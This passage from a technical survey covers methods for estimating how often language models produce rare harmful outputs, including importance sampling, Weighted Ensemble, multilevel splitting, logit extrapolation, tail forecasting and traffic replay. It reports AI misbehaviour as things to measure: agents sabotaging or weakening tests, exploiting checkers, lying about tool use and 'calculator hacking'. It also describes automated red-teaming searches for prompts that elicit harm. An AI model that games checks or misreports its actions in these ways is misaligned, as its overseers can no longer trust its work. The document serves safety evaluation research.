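S is the judge's score for response y to prompt x, and λ sets how much the score counts compared with the likelihood terms. To see what B bounds, start with the target's average of e^(λS), which rises both when misbehaviour becomes more frequent and when it becomes more severe. Importance weighting rewrites this as an average over q:

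ln [ average over p of e^(λS) ] = ln [ average over q of (p/q) e^(λS) ] ≥ average over q of [ λS + ln p − ln q ] = B(x)

The inequality is Jensen's, which states that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. If q misses some responses, the equals sign in the middle becomes "greater than or equal to" and the bound still holds. If S is just 1 for harm and 0 otherwise, the average of e^(λS) is 1 + P(H)(e^λ − 1), so

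P(H) ≥ (e^B − 1) / (e^λ − 1)

This is informative only when B is positive. If the target writes everything after a forced prefix, the continuation's probabilities cancel as before, and the two likelihood terms reduce to ln w(z).

The geometric-mean bound is closer to P(H) when the proposal reproduces more of the target's harm. Suppose the proposal produces only b and c, in the same proportions as the target does harm through them. The bound is then 0.0006. If the true rate is 0.0016 because of a, the bound is still valid but too low by a factor of about 2.6. If the proposal uses a narrow style that covers one ten-thousandth of the target's harmful runs, the bound is at most one ten-thousandth of P(H). If the proposal ever produces something the target's sampler makes impossible, ln p and B are both minus infinity.

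Transluce uses B(x) as the reward in reinforcement learning. An investigator model writes a prompt x, the proposal writes a response, and the investigator's reward is the score plus the correction for likelihood. If the target wrote the response instead, almost every prompt would get a reward of zero at first, and the investigator would have nothing to learn from. The talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* describes the bound as a way to smooth this sparse reward. The correction prevents a proposal that always misbehaves from giving every prompt the maximum score, because a prompt scores well only if the target might plausibly write the harmful response.

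Transluce's summary of the work on *3b1b Talent*, 3Blue1Brown's page introducing employers, lists Llama, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 among the models tested. The search found ordinary-looking prompts that led models to encourage self-harm. In a later study of jailbreaks, Chowdhury and colleagues made the proposal by forcing the opening of the model's reasoning, which connects the bound directly to forced prefixes. Burzyński and colleagues used a copy of the target with weakened refusals and got mixed results. Investigators trained with the bound on eight behaviours at once succeeded in about 60% of attempts on behaviours they had not trained on. Those trained on a single difficult behaviour almost always failed, often because the investigator kept refusing to write the prompts.

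EleutherAI suggests applying a similar reward to prefixes. A model initialised from the donor would learn to write openings that are likely under the target and likely to lead to an exploit. That could make the estimate for deliberate cheating more accurate. But training would start from openings about exploiting the checker, so it might never reach the ordinary reasoning that led to most of the early exploits.

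## Methods that sample from the target model or extrapolate to it

If no available source of prefixes covers the ways the target model reaches harmful outputs on its own, the evaluator can let the target write every token. Plain sampling does this, but nearly all of its runs produce harmless outputs. Several methods need fewer runs because they concentrate on partial outputs that look dangerous. Another method measures less safe versions of the model and extrapolates back to the target. These methods don't need such a source, but each makes an assumption of its own.

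### Copying the promising partial outputs

Huber and Kim introduced Weighted Ensemble sampling in 1996 to simulate proteins binding to each other. Liu and colleagues adapted it to language models in October 2026. The evaluator starts N outputs and gives each a 1/N share of the probability. The target writes all of them up to a checkpoint, where the software sorts them into groups by some sign of how likely they are to end in harm. Each group gets about the same number of places, however many outputs it contains. The software fills each group's places by drawing from its members in proportion to their shares, with repeats allowed, then divides the group's total share equally among the copies. The target continues each copy independently to the next checkpoint. At the end, the estimate of P(H) is the combined share of the harmful outputs.

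Suppose an evaluator generates 12 outputs and checks them at two points. At the first, ten look ordinary and two complain about the task. By the second, two of the complaining copies have begun to plan sabotage.

| Checkpoint | Group | Outputs before | Group's total share | Outputs after | Share of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Ordinary | 10 | 10/12 | 6 | 5/36 |
| First | Complaining | 2 | 2/12 | 6 | 1/36 |
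| Second | Ordinary | 6 | 5/6 | 4 | 5/24 |
| Second | Complaining | 4 | 1/9 | 4 | 1/36 |
| Second | Planning sabotage | 2 | 1/18 | 4 | 1/72 |

If one of the four planning outputs ends in harm and no other output does, the estimate is 1/72, or 1.4%. Twelve plain runs could only have given an estimate of zero or at least 8.3%. The shares add up to 1, so the estimate can't exceed 1, whereas some of EleutherAI's reweighted estimates did.

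### Why a bad signal causes no bias

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased for any number of outputs and any way of grouping them. The proof follows one quantity through the procedure:

T = Σ shareᵢ × r(zᵢ)

At the start every output is empty, so each r is P(H) and T equals P(H). Writing more tokens doesn't change T on average, because r(z) is the average of the continuation rates after each possible next token. Copying doesn't change it on average either. If a group has a total share of G and gets n places, each place carries a share of G/n and receives output i with probability shareᵢ/G. The group's expected contribution is then

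n × (G/n) × Σ (shareᵢ/G) × r(zᵢ) = Σ shareᵢ × r(zᵢ)

which is what it contributed before. At the end r is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for any other, so T is the estimate. The software can group outputs by anything it has seen so far, including the verdict of a poor classifier.

The grouping affects the variance because copying adds G²/n times the variance of r within the group. The best groups therefore contain outputs with similar chances of ending in harm. The signal only has to separate high chances from low ones, not predict them accurately. The method also avoids the scoring errors that can distort importance weights, because the software never computes a token's probability.

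### What the experiments found

A judge can rarely tell from the first few words of an output how it will continue, so Liu and colleagues began by grouping unfinished outputs by the model's activations, averaged over the tokens so far. At a later checkpoint, they switched to the judge's scores of the text so far.

They tested this on the small story model that continues a certain prompt with something toxic about once in 80,000 attempts. The table compares their results for 14,336 samples with the theoretical values for plain sampling.

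| Method | Standard deviation of the estimates | Estimates of zero | Efficiency relative to plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 84% | 1 |
| Random groups | 7.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 91% | 0.18 |
| Judge's score only | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 6% | 0.38 |
| Activations, then score | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3% | 2.2 |

The best version was only about twice as efficient as plain sampling. Its main advantage is that it rarely returns zero. The average estimates of the three best versions were within about 4% of the reference value, but this agreement is partly luck, because the average over 40 repetitions has a standard error of about 25% and the reference value comes from only about 13 toxic stories.

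On Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples, the average estimates for three categories of harm were off by 14%, 16% and 26%. For the first two, which occurred in 3% to 4% of outputs, the estimates varied at least as much as plain sampling's would have. For the third, which occurred in 1 output in 400, they varied by about 27% of the true rate, compared with 62% for plain sampling. The 27% is a rough figure because it comes from five repetitions.

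The weighted outputs represent everything the target writes, so an evaluator who changes the definition of harm can rescore the same outputs with a new judge and add up the shares again. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold, the steered proposal's estimate was 58% too low and the estimate from the version guided only by the score was 14% too high, while estimates from the versions guided by activations were within about 2% of the new reference value. If the new definition has little to do with the signal that guided the copying, the estimate is still unbiased, but it may be noisier than one from plain sampling.

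Weighted Ensemble can copy only what the target has already written, so some outputs have to move towards the harm early on. With 1,000 outputs, it can find harm that occurs at a rate of one in a million if the model reaches it in three recognisable steps, each of which happens 1% of the time. If the harm comes from a single unlikely step near the end, no earlier checkpoint can separate the dangerous outputs from the rest. The accidental exploits in EleutherAI's study may have been of this kind, unless the model's activations showed some earlier sign of them.

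### Raising the threshold in stages

Adaptive multilevel splitting estimates the probability of a very rare event by breaking it into a series of more common ones. The software scores each item in a sample, sets a threshold that only the top scorers pass, such as the top tenth, and discards the rest. It copies the items that pass, changes each copy slightly at random while keeping it above the threshold, and repeats with a higher threshold. If a tenth of the items pass each of six thresholds, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

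In July 2026 Parulekar and Liu applied this to Wu and Hilton's problem of how often a random input makes a given token the model's top choice. Their method, GA-AMLS, changes the model's last activation vector instead of the text. Rescaling that vector and multiplying it by one matrix gives the scores of all tokens, so the method can test a changed vector without running the whole model. It guides the changes with a distribution fitted to the activations of ordinary inputs, to keep the vectors realistic. Changing the vector directly avoids the search for an input that triggers the token, the step at which Wu and Hilton's importance sampling often failed. But the fitted distribution has to be accurate far from the activations used to fit it, and an extreme vector might not correspond to any real text.

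Parulekar and Liu also propose a way to score estimates when underestimating and overestimating have different costs. For an estimate E of a true rate P, the loss is

loss = ∫ (t − P) / (t + ε)^α dt, from t = P to t = E

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. Ignoring ε, overestimating and underestimating by the same factor give the same loss at α = 1.5. At α = 2, an estimate ten times too low gives about 4.8 times the loss of one ten times too high, and at α = 1 the ratio is reversed. To compare methods across many events, they multiply each loss by P^(α − 2), so that the same relative error gives about the same loss however rare the event is.

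The best-scoring method depended on α. When α weighted underestimates and overestimates about equally, GA-AMLS beat the best earlier method on one- and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on a two-layer model. The earlier method splits activation vectors into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent, which tends to produce overestimates. It could therefore score better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. The scoring rule requires the true rates, so an evaluator can use it to choose a method on test cases where those rates are known, but not to correct an estimate of an unknown rate.

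GA-AMLS doesn't estimate how often a model causes harm in a single context, where the randomness is in the output. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies the same product of conditional probabilities to models whose internals the evaluator can't see. Its method, RARETRAP, works through increasingly severe versions of the target behaviour and picks the thresholds as it runs.

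### Guessing where a partial output will lead

Like Weighted Ensemble, Sequential Monte Carlo extends many partial outputs together and copies the promising ones, but it uses numerical weights instead of groups. Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use it in *Sampling for Quality* to get better answers to maths and coding problems. In each cycle, the model extends each partial output, then the software weights each one and draws the next set in proportion to the weights.

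The twisted version weights partial outputs using a function ψ(z), called a twist, that estimates the probability of harm after prefix z. If the target generates the new tokens, the weight at each step is the twist after those tokens divided by the twist before them. At the last step, the judge's verdict replaces the twist in the numerator. The estimate of P(H) is the twist at the start multiplied by the average weight from each step. This estimate is unbiased for any twist that is positive wherever harm is still possible, but its variance depends heavily on the twist's accuracy.

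The ideal twist is r(z) itself. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) explain that to sample harmful outputs in their true proportions, partial outputs must appear in the proportions they have among complete harmful outputs. A score based only on the text so far doesn't achieve this, because an innocent opening can still lead to harm. Zhao and colleagues train a network to supply the twist. Yang and colleagues point out that for a yes-or-no event, the training needs examples of the event, which are hard to get when it is rare. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues avoid training by sampling several continuations of each partial output and averaging their rewards. For a harm that follows a typical opening once in 100,000 runs, nearly all those averages would be zero.

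Results for rare events are poor so far. Yang and colleagues tested their own variant, which looks two tokens ahead and has no learned twist, on ten events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶. On average it was 0.87 times as efficient as plain sampling, because repeated copying left only a few distinct openings. Liu and colleagues ran the method of Zhao and colleagues on the toxic-story prompt, and the spread of its estimates implies that it was about half as efficient as plain sampling. On Llama-3.1-8B, it returned zero in all five repetitions for the harm that occurs in 1 output in 400. Better tuning might have improved these results, since Liu and colleagues were testing the method as a rival to their own.

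In August 2026, Liu and three co-authors published a multilevel version, *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models*. In principle, intermediate levels let the twist learn from milder, more common events first. The October paper still classes it as a method that has to learn a proposal.

### Rewriting one output many times

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, change one complete output again and again. Their method needs a graded score φ(y) for the behaviour, and it samples from a tilted version of the target's distribution that favours high scores:

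p_λ(y | x) = p(y | x) × e^(λ φ(y)) / Z(λ)

A larger λ tilts the distribution further, and Z(λ) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

To draw from this distribution, the software cuts the current output at a random point and has the target generate a new ending. It always accepts the new version if the score rises. If the score falls by d, it accepts the new version with probability e^(−λd) and otherwise keeps the old one. With λ = 0.5, it accepts a 2-point drop 37% of the time. The target's probabilities cancel out of the acceptance probability because the target generated the new ending. Over many steps, this Markov chain visits outputs in the tilted proportions.

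The evaluator runs chains at several values of λ and combines them with ordinary samples. If a share a_k of the samples comes from the tilt λ_k, each output gets the weight

w(y) = 1 / Σ [ a_k × e^(λ_k φ(y)) / Z(λ_k) ]

This is the formula for mixing several sources of prefixes, with p cancelled from the numerator and denominator. The unknown Z values have to be consistent with one another, so the software can solve for them as long as neighbouring tilts produce overlapping scores.

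Dorman and colleagues tested the method on an 8-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, estimating how often it writes text that is very hard to read. With about 400 million tokens for each method, the chains reached outputs orders of magnitude rarer than plain sampling did. The most extreme outputs were mostly repetition, including a character's name that began "Trurururu" and kept repeating. Chains with a strong tilt often got stuck in such text because almost any new ending lowered the score. No independent values exist to check the rarest results, and some estimates changed by nearly their own size when the researchers doubled the length of the chains.

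Yang and colleagues then tested the method on events with known probabilities, in which a certain token appears somewhere in a ten-token output from GPT-2 Small. For an event with a probability of 6.2 × 10⁻⁴, the method estimated 6.0 × 10⁻⁴. For one at 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, its estimate was about a third too low. For three rarer events, with probabilities from 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ down to 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, the chains never produced the token. The standard convergence check didn't detect this failure because it compares chains with one another, and the chains agreed because they had all missed the event.

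The settings may explain part of the failure. The chains made the second event only about six times as common as usual, which suggests a weak tilt. Yang and colleagues used the same tilts for every event, whereas Dorman and colleagues recommend adjusting them for each event. However, tuning can't help if the only score is a yes-or-no verdict. Until the chain finds a harmful output, every change leaves the score at zero and the software accepts it, so the chain wanders as if there were no tilt. Dorman and colleagues suggest using a graded score instead, such as a count of words associated with unsafe text.

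### Extrapolating from a less safe copy

Logit Path Extrapolation, also from 2026, estimates the target's rate without having to observe the harm in the target at all. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities. The method mixes the target's logits with those of a less safe copy at every token:

mixed logits = β × target's logits + (1 − β) × copy's logits

The mixture is the copy at β = 0 and the target at β = 1. The evaluator measures the rate of harm at values of β where harm is common enough to count, fits a straight line to the logarithm of the rate, and extends the line to β = 1. If the rate is 10% at β = 0.4 and 1% at β = 0.6, it falls tenfold for every 0.2 increase in β, so the estimated rate for the target is 1 in 10,000.

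The method's developers tested it on Qwen 3 4B and a copy with its refusal direction removed. Once the rate fell below 50%, its logarithm was close to linear in β. They observed this in one pair of models, and no theory guarantees that it holds for others. In the example, if the logarithm fell 20% faster beyond β = 0.6, the estimate would be 2.5 times the true rate.

One test used the harmful requests, out of 200, that the target refused in all 100 runs. The task was to predict which of these the target would answer at least once in 100,000 runs. Extrapolation separated the two groups as well as plain sampling did with up to 30 times as many runs. The measure was AUC, which depends only on how a method ranks the requests, so it would be the same if every estimate were ten times too low. The test therefore supports using extrapolation to find the riskiest requests, but is weaker evidence that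 the estimated rates are accurate.

Extrapolation also beat importance sampling in this test, but the importance sampling used an untuned proposal. The proposal was a copy of the target model with its refusal direction completely removed, and it wrote every answer from start to finish. The test doesn't show whether extrapolation would also beat importance sampling with a tuned proposal that writes only the opening and lets the target write the rest, like that of Angell and colleagues.

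The most serious objection is that the copy may fail in different ways from the target. Suppose the target deletes a project's tests once in a million runs and weakens them once in 100,000, while the copy often deletes tests but almost never weakens them. As β falls, deletions become common but weakened tests stay rare, so the fitted line follows the deletions and misses the target's more common failure. Even if it fit perfectly, the line would give a rate of one in a million, 11 times lower than the true combined rate.

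Limiting the copy's influence would give a firmer result, a lower bound on P(H) that holds even if the copy misses some routes to harm. If the mixture can at most double the target's probability for any token, then mixing at t tokens can make any kind of harm at most 2ᵗ times as common, so P(H) is at least the mixture's rate of harm divided by 2ᵗ. That divisor is about 1,000 for 10 mixed tokens but about 10³⁰ for 100, so the evaluator would have to mix only at the few tokens where mixing matters most.

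### Choosing a method

The evaluator's access to the model rules out some methods immediately.

| Method | Access to the model | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted Ensemble | Continuing partial outputs; activations help | A signal that separates dangerous partial outputs |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Continuing partial outputs | A good guess at r(z) |
| Markov chain sampling | Continuing partial outputs | A graded score |
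| Logit Path Extrapolation | All logits at each step | A less safe copy that fails in the same ways |
| GA-AMLS | Final activations and output matrix | A question about random inputs |

If an evaluator can't make a closed model continue a half-written answer, the first three methods won't work within a single output. An agent's run, however, pauses between actions, and Weighted Ensemble could use those pauses as checkpoints if the provider lets the evaluator resume the same conversation several times. The evaluator would have to copy the agent's files and the state of its tools along with the text.

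The choice of method also depends on how rare the behavior is. When a few percent of outputs were harmful, plain sampling did about as well as any other method. For the toxic story with a probability of 1 in 80,000, the best version of Weighted Ensemble was about twice as efficient as plain sampling. For output events with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, the strongest evidence supports a trained proposal like that of Yang and colleagues, but that evidence covers only outputs of up to 50 tokens from small models.

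Markov chains have the most trouble with long outputs. If the cut falls at random in a 1,000-token output, only about 1% of changes affect the first ten tokens, and those changes discard almost all of the text that produced the current score. Weighted Ensemble handles long outputs better because its shares change only at checkpoints, whereas an importance weight changes with every token from the proposal. Logit Path Extrapolation has no weights, but it needs complete runs at every value of β, which takes a lot of compute when tasks last hours.

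Results from forced-prefix tests can guide all the methods that sample outputs. The continuation rates are direct measurements of r(z), so an evaluator can train a classifier on them and use it to group outputs in Weighted Ensemble or as a twist. If the forced prefixes are unlike the target's own, the classifier will guide the sampling badly, but it won't bias the estimate. The rates also show where to put checkpoints. If the continuation rate jumps once an agent has decided to edit the tests, a checkpoint just after that point lets the software copy the outputs that contain that decision.

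A Markov chain can start from any output, so the evaluator can start it from a harmful output found in a forced-prefix test rather than run it until it reaches one. The chain must then run long enough that its samples no longer depend on the starting output, and it may produce only outputs that reach harm in the same way. Weighted Ensemble can't start from a forced output, because its share of the target's probability is unknown.

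Before relying on extrapolation, the evaluator can take openings from the less safe copy's harmful runs and make the target continue from them. If the target rarely goes on to do harm, the copy's harmful behavior probably arises differently from the target's.

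## From one prompt to a rate in deployment

Every estimate so far applies to one context x, such as a single programming task with a fixed set of instructions. A deployed model meets millions of contexts, and its overall rate of harm is an average over them:

deployment rate = Σ d(x) P(H | x)

Here d(x) is the share of the model's use that occurs in context x, and P(H | x) is the on-policy rate in that context, written as P(H) in earlier sections.

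A few risky contexts can dominate this average. Suppose the probability of harm is 1% in one context out of 10,000 and one in ten million in all the others. The deployment rate is then about 1.1 in a million, and the risky contexts account for 91% of it. An evaluator who draws 1,000 contexts at random has a 90% chance of missing the risky ones. The estimate would then be one in ten million, about one-eleventh of the true rate, even if the evaluator measured the rate in each context perfectly.

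If contexts are cheap, each trial should therefore use a new one. A single reweighted trial says very little about its own context, but the errors average out over thousands of them. The evaluator can also draw risky contexts more often than they occur and correct for it. If the test draws contexts from d′ instead of d, the full weight of a forced-prefix trial is

[d(x) / d′(x)] × [p(z | x) / q(z | x)]

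Pinterest uses a weight like the first factor to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The company samples items in proportion to their views multiplied by a risk score, has a language model label them, and reweights the results. In three policy areas, these samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn by views alone. Relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate less precise, as oversteering a proposal does. In a simulation, raising the score to the fourth power made the confidence interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself.

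The correction requires d(x), how often each context x comes up. Pinterest can get this from view counts, and an evaluator who samples from logs of real use can get it from the logs. But nobody knows how often the UK AI Security Institute's 297 invented scenarios would come up in deployment, so an average over them depends on which scenarios the designers chose to write.

### How much the wording matters

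The wording of a request can change the rate enormously. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3, a language model from xAI, write 25 ordinary rewrites of each of 309 harmful requests, then applied their reweighted estimator to every version. When a request asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated probability that Phi-4 would answer harmfully was 5.0 × 10⁻¹². For a rewrite that asked for ways to belittle someone based on their gender, the estimate was 1.5 × 10⁻³, or 300 million times as high. If users used all 26 wordings equally often, the average rate would be at least 5.8 × 10⁻⁵, more than ten million times the estimate for the original.

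The size of this jump is uncertain. The lower figure is far too small to check, and the higher one is the largest of 25 noisy estimates, so it is probably too high. But plain sampling confirms that wording has a large effect. For each of 100 requests, Angell and colleagues drew 100 answers to the original and 100 to the rewrite with the highest estimate. Phi-4 gave at least one harmful answer to 5% of the originals and 31% of the rewrites. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 11% and 61%.

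An evaluator who tests one version of a scenario therefore learns little about how often the model misbehaves across the many ways users might set up the same task. It is safer to draw a new wording of the scenario for each trial.

### Forecasting the worst contexts

If the riskiest contexts are too rare to appear in a test, the evaluator can try to extrapolate from the riskiest ones that do appear. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They convert each test request's probability of harm, p, to a score, −ln(−ln p). For the ten highest scores, they fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high, then extend the line to rarer requests.

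A straight line on this scale means −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the requests become ten times rarer. In the table's example, −ln p halves each time.

| Share of requests at least this risky | −ln p | p | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 0.7% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.5 | 8% | Forecast |

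None of the 1,000 requests in this test is likely to produce a harmful answer, but in a deployment with 100,000 requests, the worst request is forecast to produce one about 8% of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

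Most of these experiments used a stand-in for the probability of harm, because sampling thousands of answers to every request would have taken too much compute. Jones and colleagues used the probability of one fixed sentence that gives the instructions. The model can compute this in a single pass, but it leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. In some experiments, they used the probability of a key word given the sentence up to that point. This is a continuation rate after a forced prefix, so it doesn't account for how often the model would begin the sentence.

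Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 to 500 answers per request and counting an answer as harmful if the key word appeared anywhere in it. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. However, a few hundred samples can measure only fairly common behaviour, so this result is weak evidence about rare harms. Jones and colleagues suggest importance sampling as a way to estimate the probabilities with less computation, and Angell and colleagues later supplied such a method.

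The highest probability is not a deployment rate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* also forecasts the chance of at least one harmful output when the model answers each of n requests once:

1 − Π [1 − P(H | xᵢ)], with the product over the n requests

This chance can be high even if no single request is likely to succeed. With 1,000 test requests and the fixed sentence again as the harm, the forecasts were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average.

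All of these forecasts assume that test requests come from the same distribution as deployment requests, and that the line stays straight. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with older versions of ChatGPT. They counted a reply as harmful if it began with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models they tested, by a factor of about 60 in one example they chose to illustrate a large error.

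Schwarzer and Niekum separate the causes of forecast error. Random noise in the ten highest scores tends to make the fitted line too steep and the forecast too high, which may be why Jones and colleagues found more overestimates than underestimates. If the true relationship curves, the error can go either way. If deployment contains a rare kind of request that the test lacks, the forecast is too low. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred. The scores of ordinary prompts may not reveal that such prompts exist, just as forced prefixes about deliberate cheating did not reveal accidental exploits.

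Angell and colleagues use a simpler forecast that doesn't assume a straight line. Let F(t) be the share of contexts in which the probability of harm is at most t. The chance that at least one of n new contexts exceeds t is

1 − F(t)ⁿ

If one context in 1,000 has a probability of harm above 1%, then F(0.01) is 0.999, and the chance that at least one of 1,000 new contexts exceeds 1% is about 63%. Angell and colleagues tested the formula on the 7,725 rewrites by estimating F from a random 30% of them. The formula closely predicted the worst cases in the other 70%.

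This was an easy test, because with 25 rewrites of each request, a random split would almost always put some versions of every request in both groups. The result shows that the formula can predict new wordings of familiar requests, but not that it can predict new kinds of request. The formula also can't forecast anything worse than the worst context in the test, because the measured F(t) is 1 above that point. Jones and colleagues' line extends further, but it requires a stronger assumption.

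### Replaying real conversations

An evaluator with access to real traffic can draw contexts from it instead of inventing them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took a uniform sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations, after removing identifying information, and kept each conversation up to the sampled message. A model not yet released wrote the next response. A language model graded the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share it flagged was the forecast for deployment. After the new model's release, the same grader checked its real conversations.

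The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. The main test was on GPT-5.4 Thinking, using conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment as contexts. Williams and colleagues revised these forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, but before looking at the production results. The table shows five of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 responses.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
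|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error across the releases of a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors about ten times larger. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 21 times too low, and assuming GPT-5.2's rate would have been closer. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that rates would stay the same. However, among the 11 categories whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer than that assumption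 in eight.

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite responses in conversations from its own deployment. Any difference from the production rate came from the simulation, such as different sampling software or less realistic tools. They compared these results with the ones from GPT-5.2's conversations to isolate the effect of using older contexts. The simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The two kinds of error can partly cancel, so a good forecast doesn't prove that both are small.

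Williams and colleagues recommend taking the contexts from the most recent traffic. They had sampled from long periods, but later found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week within one release than between one release and the next. Updates to the system prompt during those periods make this comparison less clear.

Williams and colleagues call the retained conversation a prefix, but in a forced-prefix test it would be the context x, because the new model writes its entire response. These conversations all occurred in use, and the sample preserves their natural proportions, whereas an invented sabotage trajectory may never occur. The remaining mismatch is that an earlier model wrote the previous replies, and the user's later messages respond to them. If the new model would have replied differently early in the conversation, the context it faced by this point would also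 have been different.

Real conversations also look less like tests. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of simulated traffic as evaluations, compared with nearly 100% of traditional tests.

Agents are harder to simulate because their tools act on files and services that change. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees and had another model imitate the tools. When the imitating model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time and a database of past tool results, a model asked to pick the real session chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would produce. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reports a similar simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misalignment as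 GPT-5.6 Sol.

Outside evaluators rarely have such logs. When Williams and colleagues repeated their ChatGPT forecasts with 100,000 WildChat conversations, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. That increase is modest given that the conversations date from 2023 and 2024. However, WildChat may be a worse guide to models from other companies, because its users were talking to ChatGPT.

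Replaying traffic is still plain sampling, so it misses rare harms. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for it, which amounts to applying the weight d(x)/d′(x) again. An evaluator with the model's token probabilities could also force prefixes within those conversations and apply both weights. Neither step helps if the new model has a tool that no earlier conversation used, because the risky contexts are then missing from the logs.

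### When the judge's mistakes outnumber the harms

The rarer the harm, the more the estimate depends on the judge. Suppose a model does harm in 1 output out of 100,000, and the judge wrongly flags 1 harmless output out of 1,000. In a million unforced outputs, the judge flags about 1,000 harmless ones and at most about ten harmful ones, so the measured rate is about 100 times too high. In general,

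measured rate = s × P(H) + f × [1 − P(H)]

where s is the share of harmful outputs that the judge catches and f is the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. For a rare harm, the second term can be many times larger than the first.

Missed harms distort the estimate less, unless the judge misses nearly all of them. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns in agents that handle transactions. With that sensitivity and no false positives, the measured rate would be about a fifth of the true rate. If the judge flags nothing, no correction can recover the true rate without human labels.

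Reweighting does not remove false positives among ordinary outputs. It restores every output to its natural frequency, including the harmless ones that the judge flags, so the estimate settles near 1 in 1,000 however many trials the evaluator runs. A test that leaves out ordinary openings avoids their false positives. In the three-kind example, the careless shortcut and planned sabotage make up 1.1% of openings, so a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would add about 0.00001 to the estimate of 0.0006. However, the judge may make more mistakes on those openings, because it can wrongly flag a model that considers sabotage and then decides against it.

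Including ordinary openings only occasionally is worse, because each one then carries a very large weight. If about one trial in a test of 1,000 opens with normal work, a false positive on that trial would raise the estimate from 0.0006 to about 0.99.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen introduced in 1978 for medical screening. It solves the equation above for the true rate:

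P(H) = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

For a rare harm, this subtracts two nearly equal numbers. In the example, the measured rate is about 0.00101 and f is 0.001, so even a small error in f is large relative to the difference. If people checked ten million harmless outputs to measure f, its standard error would still be 1 in 100,000, as large as the true rate. The judge's error rates also have to reflect the weights. Dobi and colleagues note that a judge may make more mistakes on the items with the most weight, so they measure its errors on items drawn in the same way as the main sample.

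Having people check only the positives that contribute most to the estimate is more practical. When Pinterest's estimate rises unexpectedly, the company relabels the same items and sends the most influential positives to human experts. In a forced-prefix test, reviewers can start with the largest weights and remove any false positives. Once the unread positives make up only 5% of the remaining estimate, errors among them can inflate it by little more than 5%. This is quick when weights are uneven, because a few positives account for most of the total. With plain sampling, the reviewers in the example would have to read nearly all of the thousand or so flagged outputs.

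Reviewers need clear rules as well as time. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI traced one poor score to requests to translate text containing disallowed content, though its policies allow such translations. The evaluator should also review the positives whether or not the estimate looks too high, because correcting only surprisingly high results will push the published rates down.

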